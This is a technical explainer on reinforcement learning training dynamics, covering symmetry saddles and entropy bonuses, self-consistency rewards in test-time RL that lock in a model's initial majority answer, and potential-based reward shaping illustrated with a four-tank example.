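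An entropy bonus, a common way to encourage exploration, slows escape from the symmetric policy and can prevent it. The bonus adds α times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to the training objective. In the two-tank game, this lowers the growth rate of the difference from 1/8 to 1/8 − α/4. With α = 0.1, escape from a difference of 0.01 takes about 46 time units instead of 37. Above α = 0.5, the agents return to 50–50 from any small difference.

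In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result for teams whose policies store a separate logit for every action in every situation. With a strong enough entropy bonus, gradient flow reaches the same symmetric policy from any starting point.

They want this outcome because separately trained teams can break symmetry in incompatible ways. In the two-tank game, one team might send agent 1 to tank 1 and agent 2 to tank 2, while another does the reverse. If agent 1 from the first team works with agent 2 from the second, both choose tank 1 and earn nothing.

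In the card game Hanabi, a bonus with α = 0.05 let separately trained agents cooperate almost as well with each other as with their training partners. In the game Yokai, a bonus strong enough to make every run agree produced a very poor policy.

### Using the saddle as a starting point

Ordinary training from a random start finds one way of breaking a symmetry per run. *Ridge Rider* (Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues, 2020) starts at the saddle to try to find several. It first searches for the maximally invariant saddle, which has the smallest gradient among all parameter settings that every symmetry leaves unchanged. In the two-tank game this is x = y = 0, the only setting that stays the same under both the agent swap and the tank swap. For small problems, the method finds this point by reducing the gradient while increasing the policy's entropy.

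The method then uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the expected reward curves around the saddle. Each eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction, and its eigenvalue is the curvature in that direction. In the two-tank game, the eigenvalue is 1/8 in the direction that separates the logits and −1/8 in the direction that changes both equally. Ridge Rider makes copies of the policy and moves them both ways along each direction in which the reward curves upwards. One copy would learn to send agent 1 to tank 1, and the other to send it to tank 2.

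Parker-Holder and colleagues tested Ridge Rider on random decision trees with several rewarding endpoints. It often found more than 90% of the solutions, while gradient descent found at most half in the same number of steps.

Equivalent options also produce equal eigenvalues, so strangers can coordinate on an option whose eigenvalue is unique. In one test, two players earned a lever's reward only if they both chose that lever. Seven levers had a reward of 1, two had 0.8 and one had 0.6. Strangers who each pick one of the seven best levers at random match one time in seven, for an average reward of about 0.14. Picking at random between the two 0.8 levers gives them 0.4 on average, and choosing the unique lever gives them 0.6. Ridge Rider found the unique lever consistently across independent runs because no other direction had the same eigenvalue.

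These problems were small enough for Parker-Holder and colleagues to compute the Hessian exactly, but they acknowledge that harder problems will require better ways to handle noise and estimate eigenvectors.

### Ray interference

Some plateaus near saddles have causes other than symmetry. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes one that arises when an agent learns several skills with the same network. Learning one skill must interfere with another, and the agent must learn slowly about whatever it does badly. Reinforcement learning often meets the second condition because the agent's own actions produce its training data, so an agent that rarely succeeds at a skill has few successes to learn from.

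The simplest example has two situations and two actions. The reward is 1 for choosing action 1 in situation 1 or action 2 in situation 2, and 0 otherwise. The policy has separate parameters for each situation and a shared parameter that favours the same action in both. Learning to choose action 1 in situation 1 therefore also makes the policy more likely to choose it in situation 2, where it is wrong.

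Let J₁ and J₂ be the success rates in the two situations, and write a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂). Under exact gradient flow,

dJ₁/dt = 2a² − ab

dJ₂/dt = 2b² − ab

With success rates of 0.2 and 0.05, J₁ rises at a rate of about 0.044 while J₂ falls at about 0.003. The agent masters situation 1 and gets worse at situation 2. By the time the success rates are 0.99 and 0.01, total performance improves about 640 times more slowly than when both are 0.5. The learning curve rises, stays flat for a long time, and rises again when the agent learns the second skill.

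In simulations that began with low success rates, 20% of runs passed through a plateau where the rate of improvement fell to 0.00001 or less. With eight situations, most learning curves looked like staircases, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

Removing either condition prevented the plateaus. Giving each situation its own parameters stopped the interference. Supervised training on the correct actions did not stop the interference, but it produced no plateaus because the learner was trained on the correct action even when it would seldom have chosen it. Choosing actions uniformly at random while collecting data also prevented plateaus.

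These plateaus arise because learning is coupled to data collection, and they can occur without a symmetric reward. The example is unchanged if the situations and actions are swapped together, but this symmetry is harmless because success rates that start equal rise together to 1. Schaul and colleagues found that flat plateaus became more likely as the starting rates became more unequal. In the two-tank game, by contrast, a larger initial difference between the agents shortens the plateau.

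*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a language model with 4 billion parameters, trained on a mixture of 256 hard and 256 easier maths problems. The easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the model ended up solving fewer hard problems than when it trained on them alone. When the model trained on just one hard problem and one unrelated easy problem, it quickly mastered the easy one while progress on the hard one stalled.

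*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) also reports that most of the learning signal comes from problems a model can already solve. Training raised the model's average accuracy in a single attempt but reduced the number of problems it could solve in many attempts.

Qu and colleagues got better results by showing the model the opening of a human-written solution to each hard problem. This lets the model reach some correct answers, so poor performance slows learning less. An entropy bonus did not make the hard problems solvable, and it made the model's output increasingly random.

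### How often symmetric saddles slow training

The clearest measurements come from supervised learning. In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) study saddles that appear when two hidden units compute the same thing. They trained networks with up to five hidden units from random starting weights until the weights settled. When the units had no bias terms (adjustable constants added to their inputs), 10% to 30% of runs ended with duplicated units on a flat stretch of the loss, and small disturbances did not free them. Adding bias terms removed almost all of these traps.

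Long channels near the saddles caused more trouble. Martinelli and colleagues found that these channels run parallel to the lines of saddles and that the error inside them keeps falling, but extremely slowly. Networks with bias terms had a substantial probability of entering them from ordinary random starts. A researcher could easily mistake a channel for a finished solution, although the error there was about as low as at other solutions.

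This evidence concerns symmetry between the units of a network, not symmetry in a reward. Emmons and colleagues' count of unstable games shows that such saddles can be common in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't measure how long training spends near them.

In larger versions of the two-tank game, the wait may last longer than the training run. In *Learning Progress Driven Multi-Agent Curriculum* (2022), ten agents each chose one of ten actions and earned a reward only if all their choices differed. A standard multi-agent version of PPO learned no valid strategy without a curriculum of easier tasks.

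Training with ten agents stalls for two reasons. Rewards are rare, because ten agents choosing at random succeed only 0.036% of the time. The uniform policy is also a saddle point, and with softmax policies and exact gradients, small differences between agents grow about 60,000 times more slowly than with two agents. Sampling more runs would help with the rare rewards but would not make these differences grow faster.

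Schaul and colleagues note that many deep reinforcement learning systems show no visible plateaus, even on complex tasks. But published learning curves may hide some plateaus, because researchers usually average the curves of many runs. If each run leaves its plateau at a different time, the average can rise smoothly.

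## Rewarding a language model for agreeing with itself

In the two-tank game, either way of breaking the tie satisfies the designer, so the symmetry only slows training. The problem is more serious for a language model rewarded for agreeing with itself, because any answer to a question can earn the maximum reward if the model gives it every time, but usually only one answer is correct. Training tends to settle on whichever answer was most likely at the start.

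### Majority votes as rewards

Reinforcement learning on maths problems normally requires a reference answer for each problem. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement with test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test problems themselves without showing it the answers. The model writes 64 solutions to each problem, and a program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one. Solutions with that answer get a reward of 1, and all others get 0. The model trains on 32 of the solutions, usually with GRPO, then repeats the process with new samples.

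This majority reward depends only on how many samples gave each answer. Suppose 30 samples gave 12, 20 gave 15 and 14 gave 18. If we swapped 12 and 15 everywhere, the reward would move from 12 to 15 and the total would stay the same. The reward is invariant under any relabelling of the answers, so it carries no information about which answer is correct. A model that always answers 12 gets the same reward as one that always answers 15.

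The agreement reward has the same symmetry and is easier to analyse. Each sample's reward is the probability that another independent sample gives the same answer. In a group of 16, the reward is the fraction of the other 15 samples that have the same answer.

### How a wrong answer pulls ahead

Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and B is correct. Under the agreement reward, each answer earns its own probability, so the mean reward is 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345. By the softmax formula, each logit changes at the rate pᵢ(Rᵢ − R̄). The table compares these rates with those under a majority vote in a very large group, which A would almost always win, and under a reward of 1 for the correct answer.

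| Answer | Probability | Agreement reward | Majority vote, very large group | Reward for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.022 | 0.24 | −0.14 |
| B (correct) | 0.35 | 0.00175 | −0.14 | 0.2275 |
| C (wrong) | 0.25 | −0.02375 | −0.10 | −0.0875 |

Under the agreement reward, B's logit rises slightly, but A's rises more than 12 times as fast. B's probability therefore falls from the start, at a rate of about 0.0006. If A were correct, the agreement and majority columns would be identical, and training would improve the model.

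He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1 if that answer keeps winning the vote and every update makes it more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result, which holds whether or not the most likely answer is correct. Once all samples agree, they all earn the maximum reward of 1, and training stalls, possibly with a wrong answer.

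To see how often training corrects an error, He and colleagues trained a small model separately on each of 25 maths problems, using a related reward for confident answers. In 22 cases, the model became more certain of its initial answer, right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

### How much exploration prevents collapse

Developers try to prevent this collapse onto one answer with exploration, meaning any term that keeps the policy spread over several answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang calculate how strong that term must be. They model a single problem with n possible answers, a separate logit for each answer and exact gradients. With the agreement reward and a pull of strength c towards the uniform policy, the logits change at the rates

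dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ)

where S is the mean reward, the sum of the squared probabilities.

Suppose the policy is almost uniform and one answer's probability exceeds 1/n by a small amount f. The reward raises that answer's logit at a rate of about f/n, while exploration lowers it at the rate cf. So f grows if c is below 1/n, which makes the uniform policy unstable, and shrinks if c is above 1/n.

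Hwang and Hwang prove that there are three regimes:

- When c is below 1/n, only policies committed to one answer are stable. From almost every starting point, training commits to the answer that was most likely at the start.
- When c is between 1/n and n/(4(n − 1)), both the uniform policy and committed policies are stable, so the outcome depends on the starting point.
- When c is above n/(4(n − 1)), every policy becomes uniform.

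For ten answers, the boundaries are c = 0.1 and about 0.28. At c = 0.05, the initial leader ends with a probability of about 95%. Between these boundaries, exploration can be weaker if it starts early. If the other nine answers are equally likely, preventing commitment takes a c above 0.18 when the leader has a probability of 0.2, and above 0.27 when it has 0.4.

The boundaries also depend on the reward and the group size. For ten answers and groups of 16, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, they are:

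| Reward | Only committed policies are stable below | Only spread-out policies are stable above |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.0875 | 0.2431 |
| Majority | 0.363 | 0.766 |

The majority reward needs more exploration because a vote turns a small lead into a large difference in reward. Its boundaries come from exact calculations only for policies with one leading answer and nine equally likely others, so they are less general than the results proved for agreement.

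With exact gradients, changing the learning rate does not move these boundaries, because it scales the reward and the exploration term by the same factor. Hwang and Hwang also find that a higher sampling temperature alters the speed of the collapse but cannot prevent it.

### Tests on Qwen models

Hwang and Hwang tested the agreement boundaries on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model that answered each of 64 multiple-choice questions with one of ten letters. They started from a collapsed model and slowly increased exploration. In all four runs, the model left the collapsed state at the predicted exploration level of 0.2431 or within one evaluation of it.

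They also tested a bonus for rare answers on a model that wrote out full solutions. An answer that appears N times in a group of G samples earns an extra c × log(G/N). Near collapse, a typical group that still gives a signal has G − 1 copies of the leading answer and one other answer. The leader earns 1 plus a tiny bonus, and the other answer earns only its bonus, c × log G. The other answer earns more if

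c > 1 / log(G − 1)

For groups of eight, this threshold is 0.514 when the developer adds the bonus before GRPO's division. Adding it afterwards raises the required strength by a factor of about two to three.

For this test, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 maths problems, chosen so that the leading answer at the start was wrong on half of them. They counted collapse only among problems where no answer dominated at the start and the model still gave enough readable answers. Without the bonus, 66% to 79% of these problems collapsed onto one answer after 200 steps. With a bonus of strength 0.6 added before the division, at most 1.9% collapsed in any of six runs. The same bonus was too weak when added after the division, and 62% to 77% collapsed.

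The bonus preserved correct answers among the samples but made a single sample less likely to be correct. At least one of 32 samples was correct (pass@32) on 71.0% of the problems with the bonus, compared with 56.1% without it. A single sample was correct (pass@1) 36.5% of the time with the bonus and 48.1% without it, compared with 35.4% before training.

A larger pool of correct answers is useful only if something can pick them out. When a separate scoring model chose the best of 32 samples, accuracy was 56.9% with the bonus and 52.6% without it. The untrained model reached 60.3%, so neither form of training improved best-of-32 accuracy on these problems.

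### Why exploration cannot promote a minority answer

In this single-problem model, a training rule that treats all answers alike cannot change their order, so a less likely answer never catches up with a more likely one. Exact gradients keep equally likely answers equally likely, as they did with the equal logits in the two-tank game. The equations also have only one solution through any given point, so if A and B ever became equally likely, they must have been equally likely at every earlier moment.

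In the example with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, strong exploration can bring all three answers close to one third, but B always stays less likely than A. Keeping B likely still matters if a verifier can recognise it. With a probability of one third, B appears at least once in eight samples about 96% of the time. If training lowers B's probability to 0.5%, that chance falls to about 4%.

Training can put B ahead only if something treats the answers differently. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses checks by an external tool, which can stop a popular wrong answer from winning a larger share of the vote each round. Sampling noise can also put B ahead, and so can updates from other problems, because a real model uses the same parameters for all of them.

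### The gains from TTRL

TTRL often improves models substantially. Zuo and colleagues used it to raise the pass@1 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems. The model's average over three maths benchmarks and one science benchmark rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although its science score fell slightly. The trained model's average accuracy exceeded the original model's majority-vote accuracy, so it did more than learn to always give the original model's majority answers.

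These gains depend on what the model already knows. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model separately on each of five difficulty levels of the MATH-500 benchmark, accuracy rose by 45 percentage points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest. They conclude that TTRL fails when the model lacks the knowledge the problems require. If the model's most common answer is already correct, training on the vote makes the model give that answer more reliably.

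Some of the improvement may come from learning to finish answers in the expected form. On the easiest level, the average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes early gains from self-training to better formatting.

Zuo and colleagues also offer an explanation they call a "lucky hit". On AIME 2024, the initial majority was correct on only 37% of problems, but 92% of individual rewards were correct. The model's wrong answers were so varied that most differed from the wrong majority answer and correctly earned 0. The 92% figure can be misleading, because when the majority is wrong, every correct solution also earns 0 and only wrong solutions earn 1. Training on that problem alone would still reinforce the error.

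Average accuracy can also hide losses on individual problems. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each problem across three models and two benchmarks. The models reliably solved 44.5% of the problems before training. They learned to solve 0.7% that they had been getting wrong, while accuracy fell on 21.6% that they could initially solve.

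On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but on only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which already solved most problems reliably. Llama's overall pass@1 still rose from 43.9% to 52.1% because gains on other problems outweighed the losses.

Lin and colleagues use the term "extinction window" for the early period when correct answers can still win the vote. On problems that the Llama model got worse at or never solved, the correct answer won about 58% of votes at the start of training and almost none in the final third. In the single-problem model, a correct answer with a clear lead should have won, so sampling noise or the influence of other problems probably overturned some of these leads.

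### How other problems can correct a wrong vote

A language model's parameters do not share the reward's symmetry. Relabelling the answers to one problem leaves the reward unchanged but changes which reasoning steps training reinforces, and the model may use those steps on other problems. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that, in the batches they tested, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem.

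A wrong vote therefore has little effect unless many wrong votes push the parameters in the same direction. The update from the whole batch still made correct answers more likely on 82% of the 76 training problems where the majority was wrong. Another 66 hard problems, which the model did not train on, also started with wrong majorities. After 20 training steps, 13 of them had correct majorities, about three times as many as expected from resampling alone.

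Wilson and colleagues deliberately corrupted the true rewards to show that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged, but flipping the same share based on solution length reduced the update's cosine similarity with the correct direction to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction.

Rewarding the model for matching the true answer still improved it more than rewarding it for matching the majority answer. After 20 steps, majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with true rewards. These runs used one Qwen model, and Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models can improve even when the reward is unrelated to correctness.

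He and colleagues found a similar transfer when they trained a model on 32 problems on which its initial majority answers were almost all wrong. After 100 steps, the majority answer was wrong on every training problem, yet the model had improved on two other benchmarks.

### Collapse in longer runs

Shared parameters can also spread errors. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with majority rewards. On two sets of maths problems, it matched the best accuracy of a model trained on true answers. On a larger and harder set of about 17,000 problems, its accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply while its reward jumped. By the end, it wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

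This behaviour is optimal under the majority reward, since a model that always gives the same answer always matches the majority. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training when accuracy peaks on a small set of problems with known answers. The reward can't be used to find this point, because it keeps rising as accuracy falls.

The number of training problems affects whether training collapses. He and colleagues trained the same model for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Training stayed stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more.

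Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains this with a model of N problems that have two possible answers each. Each problem has its own parameter, and all of them share one parameter that pushes every problem towards the same answer. If zᵢ is the logit of problem i and η is the learning rate, then on average

dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) F(zᵢ) + ηλ² × (average of F over all problems)

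Here F(z) is how strongly a vote reinforces a problem's current preference, and λ is how strongly the shared parameter affects each problem. For a vote among three samples, F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of one of the answers.

If the model favours one answer on half the problems and the other answer on the rest, the effects on the shared parameter cancel. But a small imbalance grows while the model is undecided on most problems, with p between about 0.21 and 0.79. The preference specific to each problem strengthens at a rate proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of problems, but the growth rate of the shared push does not depend on N. With more problems, the model stays undecided on each one for longer, so the shared push has more time to dominate.

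In Ding's simulations, collapse began when λ²N ln(F\*/F₀) reached about 2.6, where F\* is the largest value of F and F₀ is its starting value. If every problem begins with a 62% preference for one answer, this takes about 500 problems at λ = 0.1 and about 130 at λ = 0.2. In a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back. Forecasts of which networks would collapse were no more accurate than always predicting collapse, so the model explains the mechanism better than it predicts individual cases.

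Ding's results are compatible with those of Wilson and colleagues. Shared parameters strengthen whatever the updates have in common. This can be sound reasoning early in training and a preferred answer later. Wilson and colleagues studied only 20 steps, and even there the errors accumulated slightly faster than errors in unrelated directions would.

How long a model can train before collapsing depends partly on what it has already learned. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested majority rewards on several combinations of models and subjects, and only a maths-specialised Qwen model stayed stable, on maths. He et al. found that changing the training settings usually delayed collapse without preventing it. Even their most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps on the large problem set. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more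 from training on true answers.

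## Changing the reward so that the agent can learn

A majority reward contains no information about which answer is correct, so the agent cannot learn this by training longer. A reward of 1 at (1, 2, 3, 4) and 0 elsewhere does identify the right state, but an untrained agent hardly ever reaches it. The designer has to change the goal in the first case but keep it in the second, and a reward curve does not show which fix is needed.

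### Checking a reward before changing it

The designer can run the first check before any training. It involves taking a sample of states, applying changes that might matter, such as swapping two tanks, raising every level by 1 or doubling every level, and computing the reward before and after each change. This resembles metamorphic testing, which software engineers use when they do not know a program's correct output but know how its outputs for related inputs should compare. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing trained policies, includes metamorphic testing.

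If the reward stays the same, the designer has to decide whether the goal should too. A reward that ignores direction doesn't need changing if the flock may fly in any direction. The reward for the tanks does, because their order matters.

Passing the test does not prove that a reward is right. *Gimitest* likewise says that satisfying such relations is necessary but not sufficient for a program to be correct. Swaps alone would miss most of the ties in the mean-level reward, so it also helps to collect states that earn as much as the target and check each one.

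The last check is to run the starting policy and measure how much the total reward varies between runs, since low variance puts a lower limit on training time. A random agent at (4, 3, 2, 1) takes one of the shortest routes to the target about once in 38,000 attempts, so a batch of short runs will almost certainly earn no reward.

| Reward | Ignores a difference that matters? | Variance at the start | Repair |
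|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-level reward from (9, 9, 9, 9) | Yes, the order | Ample | Change the reward |
| 1 at the target, 0 elsewhere | No | Almost none | Keep the goal and add guidance |
| Variance reward with a single valve | Yes, the common level | None | Change the reward |
| Velocity variance in a flock free to choose its heading | No | Ample | None |

### Potential-based shaping

Suppose the goal is right but the agent cannot find it. The obvious remedy is a bonus for progress. Let D(s) be the total distance from the target:

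D(s) = |x₁ − 1| + |x₂ − 2| + |x₃ − 3| + |x₄ − 4|

where x₁ to x₄ are the levels of the four tanks. The designer might pay a bonus of 1 for every move that reduces D. An agent one move from the target would then earn 2 by finishing, 1 as a bonus and 1 for the target, and the run would end. But it could also step away and back for ever, earning 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. With γ = 0.9 that is worth about 4.7, so the best policy never finishes.

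Potential-based shaping avoids this by charging for steps backwards. The designer assigns each state a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for each move from s to s′

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over three moves, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

In the discounted sum of the added rewards, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum telescopes to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) after T moves. If states that end the run have a potential of 0, every completed run from the same start receives a total of −Φ(s₀), whatever route it took. In a run that never ends, γᵀ shrinks to 0 and the total is the same. Every policy's return from that start therefore changes by the same constant, which cannot change which policy is best.

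Suppose Φ(s) = −D(s), which is 0 at the target, and the agent starts at (4, 3, 2, 1), where D = 8. A move towards the target earns 8 − 0.9 × 7 = 1.7, leaving the tanks alone earns 0.8, and a move away earns −0.1. The agent therefore gets useful feedback from its first move, before it has ever reached the target. Shaping adds 8 in total to any run that reaches the target. The reward for reaching the target adds 0.48 to an eight-move run and 0.14 to a twenty-move run, so the shorter run is still better by the same amount as before.

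*Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that the potential form is also necessary when the designer has no further knowledge of the dynamics and the original reward. Any other added reward can make a suboptimal policy look best in some problem.

### Why a constant total can still help

The telescoping sum makes it puzzling that shaping can help an agent learn. If shaping adds the same amount to every complete run, it drops out of the covariance between reward and log-probability, so it changes neither the exact policy gradient nor the variance of the full discounted return.

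Shaping helps because practical algorithms rarely use the full return. PPO, for instance, evaluates an action using the rewards of the next few steps plus a learned estimate of the value that follows. Early in training that estimate is close to 0 everywhere, so the difference between 1.7 and −0.1 directly affects the policy update. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) shows that if the potential were already subtracted from the value estimate, the extra reward would cancel out and the updates would be the same as without shaping.

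Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent*, proved that a Q-learning agent with shaping makes the same updates as one that receives the original reward but starts with the potential added to its Q-values. The potential is therefore a first guess about values that experience can overwrite.

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that the guarantee covers the set of optimal policies but not the speed of learning, and that a poor potential can slow learning arbitrarily by steering exploration away from useful states.

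Even a perfect guess of the optimal values can fail as a potential if it does not suit the learner's starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, used the true optimal values as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. Q-learning converged quickly when its estimates began at 0, but did not converge within 100,000 steps when they began at 1 or −1.

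They trace the problem to the first update. If all estimates start at Q₀, an action's estimate rises when its shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls when it is below. With Q₀ = 0, whether the agent repeats an action therefore depends on the sign of its shaped reward. At (4, 3, 2, 1), leaving the tanks alone earns 0.8, so an agent that tries it first will keep doing it.

Rescaling and shifting the potential can correct the signs. One choice is Φ(s) = 1 − D(s)/9, with Φ = 0 at the target as the rule requires. From (4, 3, 2, 1), a move towards the target now earns 0.09, doing nothing earns −0.01 and a move away earns −0.11. The final move into the target earns 1 − 8/9 = 0.11, including the target's reward. The signs are right for every state within eight moves of the target. Farther out, the potential becomes negative and doing nothing earns a bonus again. With γ = 0.9, no linear function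 of distance works from (9, 9, 9, 9), 26 moves away. With γ = 0.99, the potential 1 − D/27 works from every state.

Müller and Kudenko tested Q-learning in grid worlds. When the only reward was at the goal, it found the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only if the shift matched the starting estimates. When each step gave a reward of −1 instead, results were erratic even with the matching shift, with some runs converging very quickly and others not at all.

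### Shaping in a maze with lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested how shaping affects PPO on two small navigation tasks. The agent must cross a 9-by-9 grid to a goal in the opposite corner, passing through the only gap in a line of wall or lava. Stepping into lava ends the run with a reward of 0. The agent has no memory and sees only a 7-by-7 or 5-by-5 area around it. They registered the main comparisons in advance and ran ten seeds for each condition.

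One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and another used the length of the shortest path around obstacles. The experiments also included a naive bonus that rewarded getting closer in a straight line but did not penalize moving back. The table gives the average area under the success curve, which is 1 if the agent succeeds throughout training and 0 if it never does.

| Extra reward | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view |
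|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Straight-line potential | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Shortest-path potential | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Naive bonus | 0.00 | not run | 0.00 | not run |

Without shaping, most failures on the lava task late in training were runs that timed out before finding the gap. The shortest-path potential leads through the gap, which explains why it helped there. The straight-line potential leads up to the lava, and it did not help. None of the 20 agents with the naive bonus learned either task. They moved in loops, as the tank agent would if it received a bonus for every approach.

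Shaping also had a drawback that the guarantee does not cover. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5% of runs without shaping ended in lava, compared with 53.3% with the straight-line potential. This happened because, under the zero-potential rule, any move that ends the run earns a positive bonus of −Φ(s) when the potential is negative everywhere else. Halfway along the route, a step into lava earned about 0.5 and the best step towards the goal about 0.12. Successful and fatal runs receive the same shaping total, and only success earns the task reward. A trained agent therefore still has no reason to choose lava, but one that looks only a few steps ahead has not yet learned this.

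On the wall task with the smaller view, three of the ten agents with the shortest-path potential never learned, although every agent without shaping did. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small bonus for standing still was the cause, so they shifted the potential to turn the bonus into a penalty. Two of ten agents still failed to learn, and the cause is still unknown. The shift that works for a Q-learning table may not be enough for PPO with a neural network.

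### What shaping cannot repair

A potential can only separate states to which it gives different scores. If Φ(g·s) = Φ(s) for a transformation g, then

F(g·s, g·s′) = γΦ(g·s′) − Φ(g·s) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = F(s, s′)

and the extra reward has the same symmetry as the potential. Suppose the designer keeps the reward of 1 at the target but uses the potential −|m(s) − 2.5|. Shaping then guides the agent from (9, 9, 9, 9) to a mean of 2.5, which narrows the search from 10,000 states to 282. It gives no help in choosing among the 24 orderings of the target, and the agent has to find the right one by chance.

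The reverse combination fails at a deeper level, because staying in the wrong order gives a higher return than correcting it. Suppose the reward is the mean-level reward, −|m(s) − 2.5|, and the potential is −D(s), which does distinguish the orderings. An agent at (4, 3, 2, 1) that leaves the tanks alone for ever receives 0.8 a step from shaping, a discounted total of 8. If it goes to the target in eight moves and stays there, shaping also gives it 8. But every second move on the way takes the mean off 2.5, which reduces the return by about 0.75, to about 7.25.

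So shaping preserves the goal even when the goal is mistaken. Many policies tie for best on the way down from (9, 9, 9, 9), so the potential might steer a learner towards the right order there. But this isn't guaranteed, and once the agent has settled at (4, 3, 2, 1), the optimal action is to stay. The designer has to add −D(s) to the reward itself, which lowers the reward by 8 on every step the agent spends at (4, 3, 2, 1).

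### Restoring the missing distinction

The fix depends on what information the reward formula discards. If it discards the order of the tanks, the new reward has to depend on which tank holds which level. Comparing each tank with its own target, as −D(s) does, is enough. Giving the tanks different weights in a single average is less reliable, because it still reduces four levels to one number, which other states can share. For example, the weighted sum x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ + 4x₄ is 30 at (1, 2, 3, 4) and smaller for every other ordering of those levels, but it is also 30 at (3, 0, 9, 0).

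If the reward stays the same when every value shifts by the same amount, the formula needs a fixed reference point. If the designer of the single-valve system also penalises the distance of the mean from 2.5, the reward in the starting state (6, 7, 8, 9) is −5, and each turn of the valve in the right direction raises it by 1.

A reward must use fixed units to distinguish states that differ only in scale. The coefficient of variation is the same for (1, 2, 3, 4) and (2, 4, 6, 8), but the standard deviation in units of water is 1.12 for the first state and 2.24 for the second.

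Standardised scores don't change when a state is shifted or rescaled, because the formula recomputes the mean and standard deviation for every state. Using the target's mean and standard deviation, 2.5 and 1.118, for every state makes the scores sensitive to both changes. The average fourth power is still 1.64 for (1, 2, 3, 4), but it becomes 171 for (2, 4, 6, 8) and 522 for (6, 7, 8, 9). It remains 1.64 for (4, 3, 2, 1), because the average still doesn't depend on the order of the numbers.

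After an edit, the designer may want to know whether the new reward differs from the old one in more than shaping or scale. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) defines a distance that measures this. It converts each reward to a standard form that removes potential-based shaping, then compares the results by their correlation, which doesn't depend on scale. Doubling the reward or adding shaping with −D(s) as the potential would leave the distance at 0, but replacing the mean-level reward with −D(s) would make it positive.

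### One average shared by many agents

An average can also hide who did what. Suppose N agents each choose 0 or 1 at random and all receive the average of their choices as a reward. An agent that switches from 0 to 1 raises the reward by 1/N. Meanwhile the other N − 1 agents are choosing at random too, and their choices move the average with a standard deviation of √(N − 1)/(2N). The ratio of the agent's effect to this noise is

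(1/N) ÷ (√(N − 1)/(2N)) = 2/√(N − 1)

For 101 agents, the ratio of effect to noise is 0.2. An agent would need about 400 runs before the difference in reward between its two choices was twice the standard error of its estimate. With 10,001 agents, it would need about 40,000 runs. Rewarding agents with the total instead of the average does not help, because the effect and the noise both grow by a factor of N.

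Unlike in the case of the agent with a single valve, the exact gradient here is not zero, so each agent would learn to choose 1 if it could average over enough runs. But a sampled gradient is mostly noise from the rest of the team, a problem researchers call multi-agent credit assignment.

Difference rewards remove that noise by comparing what happened with what would have happened if one agent had acted differently. Agent i receives

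Dᵢ = R(all actions) − R(the same actions, with agent i's replaced by a default)

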